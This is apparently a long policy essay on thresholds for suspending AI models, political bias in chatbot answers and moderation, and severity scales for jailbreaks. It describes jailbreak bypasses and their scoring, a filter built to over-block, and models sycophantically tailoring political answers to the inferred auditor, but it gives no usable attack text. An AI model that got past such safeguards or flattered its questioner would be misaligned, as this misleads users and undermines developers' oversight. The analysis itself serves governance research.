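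A team's politics may also affect its thresholds even if the team favors no group. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) cites research in which liberals gave more weight to avoiding harm, relative to other values, than conservatives did. A mostly liberal team might therefore set a higher *M* in all cases and suspend models sooner. Because that research concerned moral judgment in general, it is a reason to check a company's decisions but doesn't prove that they are skewed.

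### Other judgments behind the numbers

Someone has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can weigh *F* against *M*. In November 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a draft on "intolerable" AI risks that covered malicious use of dangerous capabilities. Three months later, after a workshop and written comments, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) added discrimination, economic disruption and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Almost any political movement wants to alter some norms, so people will disagree about which alterations are unwelcome.

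The people who set thresholds must also decide whose harm counts. New York City judged its business chatbot partly by feedback from the people who used it. That feedback would not have included a waiter whose employer kept some of the tips on the chatbot's advice, because the waiter was not a user.

The baseline matters as well. Many developers count only the risk that a model adds to existing risk, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that they measure it from different starting points, one of which is human performance. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false rumor about a political candidate, and the rumor is already widespread on social media. The chatbot adds little harm if the user would otherwise have been scrolling through those posts, but much more if the user would otherwise have consulted an encyclopedia.

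Setting a threshold also requires a judgment about how many mild harms are as bad as one grave harm. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take an example from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, in which either one person is disabled for a year or 365 people are disabled for one day each. The number of lost days is the same, but someone who thinks each further day harms a person more than the last will find the first case worse. Developers have a similar problem when they compare an update that flatters hundreds of millions of people, most of whom it hardly harms, with a chatbot that may have contributed to one suicide.

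Finally, someone has to bear the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Raman and colleagues recommend erring on the side of safety and making developers show that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms during training also puts the burden on the developer, because work pauses unless staff can clear the alarm. New York did the opposite and kept its chatbot online while staff investigated the problems.

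If nobody can estimate *p* at all, the formula can't show whether to suspend a model. Jeffrey discusses an alternative from the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. In its simplest form, this means suspending a model whenever a missed harm would be worse than a wrongful suspension, however unlikely the harm. Jeffrey thought this far too pessimistic as a general rule but right in some circumstances, which he could not specify. Choosing between Wald's rule and the formula requires a judgment about how cautious to be.

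### Fable 5's safety margin

Companies rarely admit to accepting more of one error to reduce the other, but Anthropic did so when it described Claude Fable 5's filters against dangerous hacking requests. It deliberately set the filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that only a request that looks very clearly safe gets through. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected the refusals to frustrate users, but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

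The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak. A trick that gets slightly past the filter reaches only requests that were probably harmless, and Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon's researchers found was of this kind. The government responded to the same bypass by barring foreign nationals from the model, which led Anthropic to suspend it for everyone.

The formula also works for a single request. If helping one attacker is 199 times as bad as refusing one honest programmer, the threshold is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The filter should then block a request that is 99% likely to be innocent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company can sensibly block requests when most of them are harmless. A refusal also matters less to the user because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. Suspending all of Fable 5 was much worse for its users, so a suspension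 needs a higher probability of harm than a refusal, or a much worse harm.

Anthropic gave a success rate for its new filter against the Amazon technique, but no figure for the harmless requests that the filter also blocks. Its proposed scale for jailbreaks has a similar gap. The scale would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. These criteria all concern the likelihood or size of the harm from a jailbreak, not how much a response would hurt legitimate users. A government that relied on the scale alone would therefore still have no way to decide when a shutdown is worth it.

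### Leaving the decision to someone else

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that a batch of vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will be wrong about one of those uses. By the same reasoning, AI testers could report a 30% chance of serious harm and let readers decide whether that risk is acceptable. A hospital and a games company could then both be right to make different decisions about the same model.

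Jeffrey admitted that this view had great difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence yields probabilities, and scientists don't in practice attach a probability to every law they teach. Rudner had also objected that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey denied that this was acceptance, but he called the objection one of the weightiest.

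Douglas's reply is more damaging in the case of AI. Scientists make some choices so early that decision-makers never learn of them. An executive who reads "30%" can't tell how the testers labeled doubtful answers or what they counted as serious.

Philosophers still disagree about how much of Jeffrey's view is right. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, argues that an ideal reasoner would not have to make value judgments, though in some cases it should. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defense of Jeffrey, while Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, holds that anyone who gives scientific advice to policymakers has to make value judgments for practical reasons. Uygun Tunç and Tunç attack the argument from inductive risk more directly. They argue that social values belong in the decision whether to act on a hypothesis, for example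 by selling a batch of a product or holding it back, but not in the separate judgment of whether the evidence supports it.

Pulling a model is an action, so even these critics leave room for values in the decision. Jeffrey's proposal works as a division of labor in which testers can estimate *p*, publish how they labeled doubtful cases, and leave *F* and *M* to someone accountable for the choice, but the threshold still contains a value judgment no matter who makes it.

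### Using a published specification as the trigger

A developer could try to avoid making judgments about harm by acting only when a model departs from its published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. This partly works, because staff can compare an answer with a text written before the scandal, and the comparison doesn't depend on who is complaining.

Fixing a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to move it after seeing the results. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise experts to agree on thresholds while designing a test, because disputes do more damage once the results are in. But a company that can no longer move its threshold has more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that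 regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

The trigger treats everyone who complains the same way, but it favors the values written into the specification. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. If the company's specification had contained that line, Grok could have dismissed accurate reporting and still followed the specification. A trigger that catches only departures from the specification will never catch a bad instruction within it. Khlaaf and Myers West make a related point about engineering, where safety includes hazards that come from what the designers intended.

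Large models also depart from their specifications constantly, so the company still has to decide which departures are serious enough to justify suspension, and that decision again depends on *F* and *M*.

### Harms that nearly everyone condemns

Some outputs don't seem to need such weighing. Raman and colleagues found relative consensus among the safety frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the main dangers, including cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass killing. A developer can treat help with a bioweapon as a harm without taking a political side.

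People who agree that an outcome is terrible still have to decide how much risk of it to accept. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the British nuclear industry, where the yearly risk of death that each plant poses to an individual member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Someone had to choose both limits, and one is 100 times the other. Similarly, in the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government both wanted to prevent cyberattacks but disagreed about whether a minor jailbreak justified the government's order.

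Consensus is more useful when the facts are nearly certain. If all reasonable reviewers think a missed harm is between one and nine times as bad as a wrongful suspension, their thresholds lie between 10% and 50%, so they will all suspend a model with a 90% chance of doing serious harm. This helps explain why so few people defended keeping Grok's replies on in July 2025. Nobody had to guess whether Grok would praise Hitler, because it had already done so in public and was still posting. An allegedly slanted answer about taxes is much harder to judge, because people disagree about whether it is slanted, how much harm it does and whether removing it would do more harm.

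### Who may set the tolerance for risk?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over the decision about how much risk society will tolerate, which belongs to the public. They rely on Starr, who thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept, taking account of public attitudes. He considered it a mark of autocracy for experts to make that decision themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse the AI industry of using an arms race with China to justify lower standards than governments set for nuclear power during the Cold War.

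Some evidence suggests that companies decide alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of zero for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. But a lack of public limits doesn't show that companies seized the decision. Anyone who releases a model accepts some risk, so developers will keep choosing how much risk to tolerate until governments do. Khlaaf and Myers West are also writing mainly about military systems, where a wrong threshold can kill people.

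Koessler and colleagues make a limited case for developer discretion. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, although governments know more about attackers and society's weak points. Estimates of AI risk are also so unreliable that a fixed limit could force a bad decision. They therefore want companies to start setting risk thresholds now, but to treat them as one consideration among several. A company might reasonably keep a rule even when its own risk estimates count against it, if the model has large benefits or the estimates look weak. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives milder support, describing companies' own frameworks as a possible route to agreement across the industry. Still, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. Anthropic, after its dispute with the government, also asked for "strong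 regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers.

The democratic argument is strongest for deaths and large financial losses, where officials have long experience of setting limits and usually gain nothing from setting them higher or lower. It is weaker for political speech, because a government has an obvious interest in treating a chatbot's insults against it as a serious harm, as China's rules illustrate. Leaving the choice to developers avoids that conflict but creates another, because owners have political interests too. Musk, for example, ordered changes to Grok after it gave an answer he disliked. A legislature could reduce both dangers by requiring developers to publish the weights they use without choosing the weights for them.

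## Are the responses politically lopsided, and how could anyone tell?

Developers don't publish how they weigh different harms, so anyone who suspects them of favoring one political side has to infer it from what they do. The public record is too limited to show whether companies' decisions to pull models favor one side. It does support the narrower claim that Elon Musk had Grok changed because he disliked its politics. Researchers know much more about political slant in models' answers, but that is a separate issue from slant in decisions to pull models.

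### Three charges

The first charge is that companies pull a model quickly when it offends the left's concerns, such as racism, and slowly or never when it offends the right's. Conservatives made a similar charge about social media before they made it about chatbots. In the 2024 vice presidential debate, J.D. Vance accused "big technology companies" of "silencing their fellow citizens". *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the assumption behind this charge, that left-leaning moderators apply a double standard when deciding which posts break the rules.

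Companies have a plausible commercial motive for lopsided responses. The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, which rejects the strongest accusations against ChatGPT, still calls the risks to a company's reputation "starkly asymmetrical". It argues that Gemini's pictures of Black Nazis brought awkward headlines, while Grok's praise of Hitler permanently put off many potential customers. A company that cared only about sales would then act faster on failures like Grok's. But Google paused Gemini's images of people for six months, and Grok was back on X within days.

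The second charge is that companies change a model faster when a powerful politician or the owner complains, whatever the complaint is about. Democrats feared that President Trump's order against "woke AI" would tilt chatbots to the right, according to Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, which reprints a *Washington Post* investigation. So far there is little sign of a general tilt. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* found that chatbots other than Grok had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

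The third charge, aimed at the people who make the first, is that one side's outputs or users receive more sanctions because they break the rules more often. All three charges could be true at once. A company might apply a double standard to insults, give in to senators, and also face more violations from one side.

### Why unequal outcomes do not prove unequal rules

The best evidence for the third charge comes from suspensions of people's Twitter accounts. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied users who had shared hashtags about the 2020 US presidential election. From 100,000 such users, the researchers randomly drew 9,000, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020 (MIT Sloan, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, 2024). Nine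 months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second.

The researchers then compared the news links that each group had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because many conservatives think fact-checkers are biased, the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats. By that sample's ratings, the median Trump supporter in the study had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. A large gap remained when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

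*New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that neutral policies, which penalize users for what they share and ignore their politics, would still suspend the two groups at different rates.

Suppose one rule, applied to two groups, catches 90% of the people who violate it and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that group A has 40 violators per 1,000 people and group B has 10.

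| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 40 | 10 |
| Violators sanctioned (90%) | 36 | 9 |
| Others wrongly sanctioned (1%) | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Total sanctioned | 45.6 | 18.9 |
| Share of sanctions that are mistakes | 21% | 52% |

The rule treats every violator alike and every innocent person alike, yet it sanctions about 46 people in group A and 19 in group B. Group A will complain that it gets more than twice as many sanctions, and group B could complain that most of its sanctioned members did nothing wrong. Both complaints would be accurate, but neither would show that the rule favors anyone.

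### Objections to the Twitter study

Nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended these accounts. The accounts' politics and the quality of the news links they shared were so closely correlated that the data can't separate their effects, and the researchers accept that Twitter may also have been biased. The nine months studied included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so some suspensions may have had nothing to do with news links. The study shows that a neutral rule could have produced a gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove bias, but it doesn't show that Twitter's rule was neutral.

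A site's rating is also a crude measure, since an unreliable site can publish a true story. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead. They used Community Notes, in which X's users write corrections to misleading posts and vote on each other's. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Of 19,569 notes that passed this test between January 2023 and June 2024, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Republicans did not post more than Democrats in a random sample of posts. It is hard to attribute the gap to liberal fact-checkers, although volunteers choose which posts to check and the ratio fell to 1.7 under one of the methods for guessing a user's party.

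A harder objection is that choosing the rule is itself political. Appel, Pan and Roberts showed people false headlines and found strong evidence that Democrats and Republicans differ over whether misinformation should be removed at all, apart from any dispute about what is false. A different rule might also affect different people. In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) analyzed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic, so a strict rule against toxicity could have affected them more.

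Democrats and Republicans also object to different offenses. In a survey of 3,057 people reported in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Democrats were more likely to say they would block someone for false, nasty or racist content, and Republicans were more likely to say they would for "woke" content. A company that bans racism but has no rule about "woke" content can apply its rules evenly and still take the Democrats' side about what counts as a violation. The Twitter study doesn't resolve this problem, because it tests whether a neutral rule can have unequal results, not which rule a neutral company would choose.

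### Equal outcomes can hide unequal rules

A company might respond to such complaints by making the totals match. In the worked example, it could ignore more of group A's violators until it sanctioned 18.9 people per 1,000 in each group. The published totals would then look fair, even though the company would be catching 23% of the violators in group A and 90% of those in group B.

A developer that pulled one chatbot for insulting the left and another for insulting the right would look balanced, even if it had ignored ten equally serious insults to one side. Counting the models it pulled therefore can't show whether it is biased unless we also count the failures after which it pulled nothing.

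### Too few cases to compare

There may be too few public cases to detect even a blatant double standard. Suppose five incidents offended the left and all five led to a pull, while five similar incidents offended the right and only two of them did. The pull rates would be 100% and 40%. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, gives about a 17% chance of a gap at least this large, favoring either side, if political direction made no difference.

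Three of the ten incidents did not lead to a pull, and three incidents can be chosen from ten in 120 ways. In 10 of these, all three offended the right, and in another 10, all three offended the left. The probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance, in either direction, is therefore 20 out of 120, or about 0.17. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out chance. With twice as many incidents and the same rates, the probability would fall to about 0.01. A subtler double standard, such as pulling 80% of models that offend one side and 60% of those that offend the other, would take more than 80 incidents on each side to detect reliably.

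The real cases provide even less evidence of political lopsidedness. Ten of the fourteen well-known cases from 2016 to 2025 can be sorted roughly by the American political divide. Three of the seven that mainly offended the left or minorities led to a pull, as did two of the three that mainly offended conservatives. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1, so these cases contain no evidence of a difference. The sorting is also open to dispute, since many conservatives were appalled when Grok praised Hitler.

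Response speeds are also hard to compare because the public dates usually mark a launch or update, which may come well before the complaints. A fair comparison would measure from when each company learned of the problem, but companies seldom publish that date.

### Asking users whether answers are slanted

Incidents are rare, so researchers often test the models' answers, which they can collect by the thousand. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Democrats saw this slant too, though less of it than Republicans did. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, while Google's were statistically indistinguishable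 from neutral.

The researchers repeated the exercise in late summer 2025. Hall (2025) reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that this time people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, a few months after Musk had promised to stop it from repeating the media's views. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted higher in quality.

This method lets the public decide what counts as slant, which is fair on questions of values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. It works less well when one side has the facts wrong, because people may consider an accurate answer biased. Hall acknowledges this problem and also that a neutral tone can favor the status quo.

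### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI models as graders, which is cheaper than hiring thousands of people. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, running from an emotionally charged liberal one to an equally charged conservative one. A model then scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults:

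- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

GPT-5's bias score was about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

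Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts, which come closer to testing for double standards. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay in favor of the Democrats' health policy and one in favor of the Republicans'. The grader checks whether the model put similar effort and evidence into both. Across 1,350 pairs, it rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

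Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so small differences between companies mean little. The main grader was also a Claude model. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* records that when the two models disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, and whether that counts as bias is a matter of judgment.

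Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves, because a grading model may miss a slant it shares and the public is unlikely to trust the result. Hall, who discloses paid work for Meta, also found that models' ratings of bias often differ from people's. The criticism applies less to Anthropic's published prompts and grading instructions, which anyone can run with another grader.

### How much depends on the question

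Small changes in a test can reverse its result. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked newer models the questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Schaul reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. The *Post* limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test and removed these limits one at a time.

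| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer other countries for their resources, and "yes" is not the standard conservative answer to that. The answers still leaned left after these questions were removed. Under a stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, though most included a serious discussion of the right's arguments. So the *Post* exaggerated how one-sided the answers are in normal use, but it was right that they lean left. A study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found a similar lean using several methods.

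Models' answers also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions that Americans had already answered. On the 500 questions that most divide the parties, 70% to 77% of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. When the prompt began by saying the user was a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. Saying the user was a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%.

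Törnberg and Schimmel think the models treat an anonymous questioner as an academic and give the answer they predict an academic would want. When the researchers asked the models what the questioner hoped to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. This is suggestive, but the researchers concede that a model's account of what influences it is unreliable. The answers also had less room to move further left. Whatever the explanation, a critic who wants to show that a model leans left can ask anonymously, and a company that wants to show the opposite can ask as a Republican.

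### Audits from the 2026 elections

Tests of newer models have produced seemingly contradictory results because they asked different questions. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, describes a study in which the research studio Convovo ordered two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

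The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, tested the answers people actually see. In the last days before the midterms, 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. It recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.1 standard deviations, a small shift that came from what they emphasized. These preliminary results suggest that a forced choice brings out a preference ChatGPT hardly ever states in ordinary use, but they also show that two voters can get slightly different slants from the same product.

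In Sweden, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology had six models write 148,000 texts on 107 political issues before the autumn election. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed sharply on migration, crime and gender. Because the political middle differs between Sweden and the United States, a model could give the same answers in both countries and count as neutral in only one.

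### A slanted model and a slanted decision

None of these tests measures how a company responds to failure. A developer that knows its model leans left might be especially quick to correct insults to conservatives because it worries about being accused of bias, while a developer with a balanced model might still react only when the left complains. Grok 4 passed 96% of Anthropic's pairs within months of the Hitler scandal, so a good average score also doesn't rule out a rare and extreme failure.

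Slant affects how many failures each side has to complain about. If ordinary answers lean left, conservatives will find more of them objectionable, and a company with a neutral rule will make more patches after conservative complaints. Someone who counted only the patches might conclude that the company was giving in to the right. This is the same problem as in the worked example, but with outputs instead of people.

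A slant score is also a poor guide to how a model would behave as a moderator, which matters if a company uses a model to sort complaints. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that most leaned libertarian left, though the wording and answer format had a large influence. It also gave models political personas and found that the effects varied across other tasks and did not simply follow the persona's position on the political compass.

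### Matched cases

A direct test of a double standard needs matched cases, which are pairs of incidents or test prompts that differ only in political direction or in the group affected. Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) did something similar on Twitter in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*. They created automated accounts that began by following different news sources but behaved alike, which let them separate the platform's effect from that of its users. They found no strong or consistent political bias in the news feed, although conservative accounts came across more low-credibility content through their connections.

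Having staff judge invented incident reports could show whether decisions to pull a model are politically lopsided. In one version of a report, a chatbot has told 40,000 users that a Democratic senator took bribes. The other version is identical except that the senator is a Republican. Each reviewer sees only one version and decides whether to patch the model, suspend it or leave it alone.

Comparing pairs like this takes far fewer cases than tallying scandals. Suppose the reviewers reach the same decision on both versions in 88 of 100 pairs, and are stricter about attacks on Democrats in 10 of the other 12. If the target's party made no difference, those 12 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would occur only about 4% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence of a double standard, though a modest one, since most decisions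 matched.

Matching the pairs is difficult because the same insult may harm one group more than another. A politically balanced panel could rate the severity of each version beforehand, as the balanced sample rated news sites in the Twitter study. If Democrats and Republicans on the panel disagree, the pair isn't a clean match, and its results should be reported separately. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also be more careful than they would be late at night under political pressure. Researchers therefore also need to check the results against real incidents, matched as closely as possible.

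### Evidence that would settle each charge

A company would have to disclose its full record of failures, including fixes it never announced and complaints it rejected, to settle the first charge. The charge would be correct for that company if it acted sooner or more strongly on outputs that offended the left than on equally severe and widespread outputs that offended the right. If neither real nor invented pairs of such outputs showed a difference, the charge would be wrong, even if the company had pulled more models after complaints from the left.

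Testing the second charge requires knowing who complained and when. It helps most to compare cases where an ordinary user and a powerful person reported the same fault at different times. Robby Starbuck's lawsuit and Senator Blackburn's letter to Google come close, but they concerned different false statements. Companies could also test their staff by sending them identical complaints under different names. Part of the charge needs no further testing for Grok, because xAI changed Grok's instructions after Musk objected to an answer. This shows an owner's influence at xAI, but it is weak evidence about other companies, where no comparable sequence of events is public.

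Testing the third charge requires a count of violations that doesn't rely on complaints. Researchers would fix a rule in advance, draw a random sample of a model's outputs, and have a balanced panel decide which ones break the rule. They could then calculate how many sanctions an evenly applied rule would produce in each direction and compare this with the company's actual sanctions. If the numbers matched, different rates of violation would explain the imbalance. Any gap would be evidence for one of the other two charges. No count of violations could answer people who think the rule itself is partisan.

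## How could a developer write criteria that hold across political cases?

A developer could grade harmful speech much as engineers grade security flaws. It would define each kind of failure, score it on fixed scales and set a response for each score before knowing whom the next failure will offend. The leading developers' safety frameworks have no such system for offensive or political outputs.

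The closest published attempt concerns hacking. In July 2026, after the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic released an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it was developing with its partners to grade jailbreaks.

### How the jailbreak scale works

A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
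- **Breadth** is the number of different attack tasks the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

The reviewer adds up the scores, and the total gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. According to Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many attack tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless database example from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

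The total sets the minimum level. Reviewers cannot lower it, but they may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance because no fix is likely soon or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another known flaw.

A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak today rates CJS-0, because attackers can find the flaw with any scanner.

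### Judgments the scale exposes and leaves open

The draft puts several value judgments in writing, where critics can object to them. It counts only harm beyond the baseline of existing tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The draft also adds up the scores, so a point for discoverability counts as much as a point for capability gain. Discretion can only raise a rating, which implies that underrating a jailbreak is a worse mistake than overrating it.

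The scale does not cover some other judgments. It presupposes a list of tasks that Fable 5 should refuse, which Anthropic based largely on whether a task helps attackers much more than defenders. The list includes some techniques that defenders use regularly. The draft also does not specify a response for any level.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, goes a little further. Its rival scale scores a jailbreak on how many kinds of request it works for, whether it holds up over long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can reproduce it. CNAS also lists responses in order of strength, from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access, but doesn't match them to scores.

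Developers also grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that this gives them a reason to understate it, since admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. The paper also found that Anthropic lets anyone report a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement, but requires one for jailbreaks that concern chemical or biological weapons. It attributes the difference to outside pressure after the government's order, not to the size of the risk. The evidence is circumstantial, but outside pressure could easily affect rules on speech too, where some groups are much better than others at applying it.

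The rule against lowering a score would prevent leniency but not political bias, because a company could still raise scores selectively. Suppose it gives two insults the same score, then raises one because the staff find it especially upsetting. The company has followed the rule but treated the two targets differently.

The baseline transfers even less well. Slurs, conspiracy theories and false rumors are easy to find online, so a hateful answer would nearly always score zero for capability gain. But when a chatbot tells a Jewish user that Jews are liars, the harm doesn't depend on whether the user could have read the same thing elsewhere, so a scale for speech needs a different starting point.

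### Software flaws and product recalls

Anthropic modeled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0.0 to 10.0. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) lists the factors in version 3.1, including how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what access it requires, and how much it damages the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. A fixed formula turns the ratings for these factors into a score.

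CVSS gave the industry a common way to rate the severity of security flaws, but many organizations also used the score to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the US government has now dropped this approach for its own agencies. The score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. Similarly, the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

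Scales can also miss harms their designers did not anticipate. *SkillVetBench* (2026) tested add-on skills for AI agents and found that the ones exposing data averaged only 1.84 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, although an AI judge flagged them as suspicious.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls of food, medicines and medical devices into three classes. A Class I product has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. A Class II product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm. A Class III product is unlikely to cause any harm. The FDA assigns the class even when the manufacturer started the recall, and its staff pay particular attention to people at greatest risk, such as children.

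| Scale | What it grades | Levels | Who assigns the level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJS draft | Jailbreaks | 5 | So far, the developer | Nothing fixed |
| CVSS | Software flaws | 0.0 to 10.0 | Usually the vendor or a public database | Each organization sets its own deadlines |
| FDA recall classes | Food, medicines, devices | 3 | The regulator | The class helps determine how far the recall and public warnings go |

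The FDA's recall classes are crude, but they combine severity with probability and reversibility, and they don't depend on how angry customers are. A developer could classify harmful model outputs the same way, though it would lack the FDA's authority, and the harm would be much harder to verify than food poisoning.

### An illustrative schedule for speech

The schedule below illustrates what a developer would have to decide. No developer uses it, and its numbers are invented. Someone with different values could change any of them.

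| | Endorses violence against a group | Demeans a group | Invents a crime by a real person | Gives only one side of a disputed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, from 1 to 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
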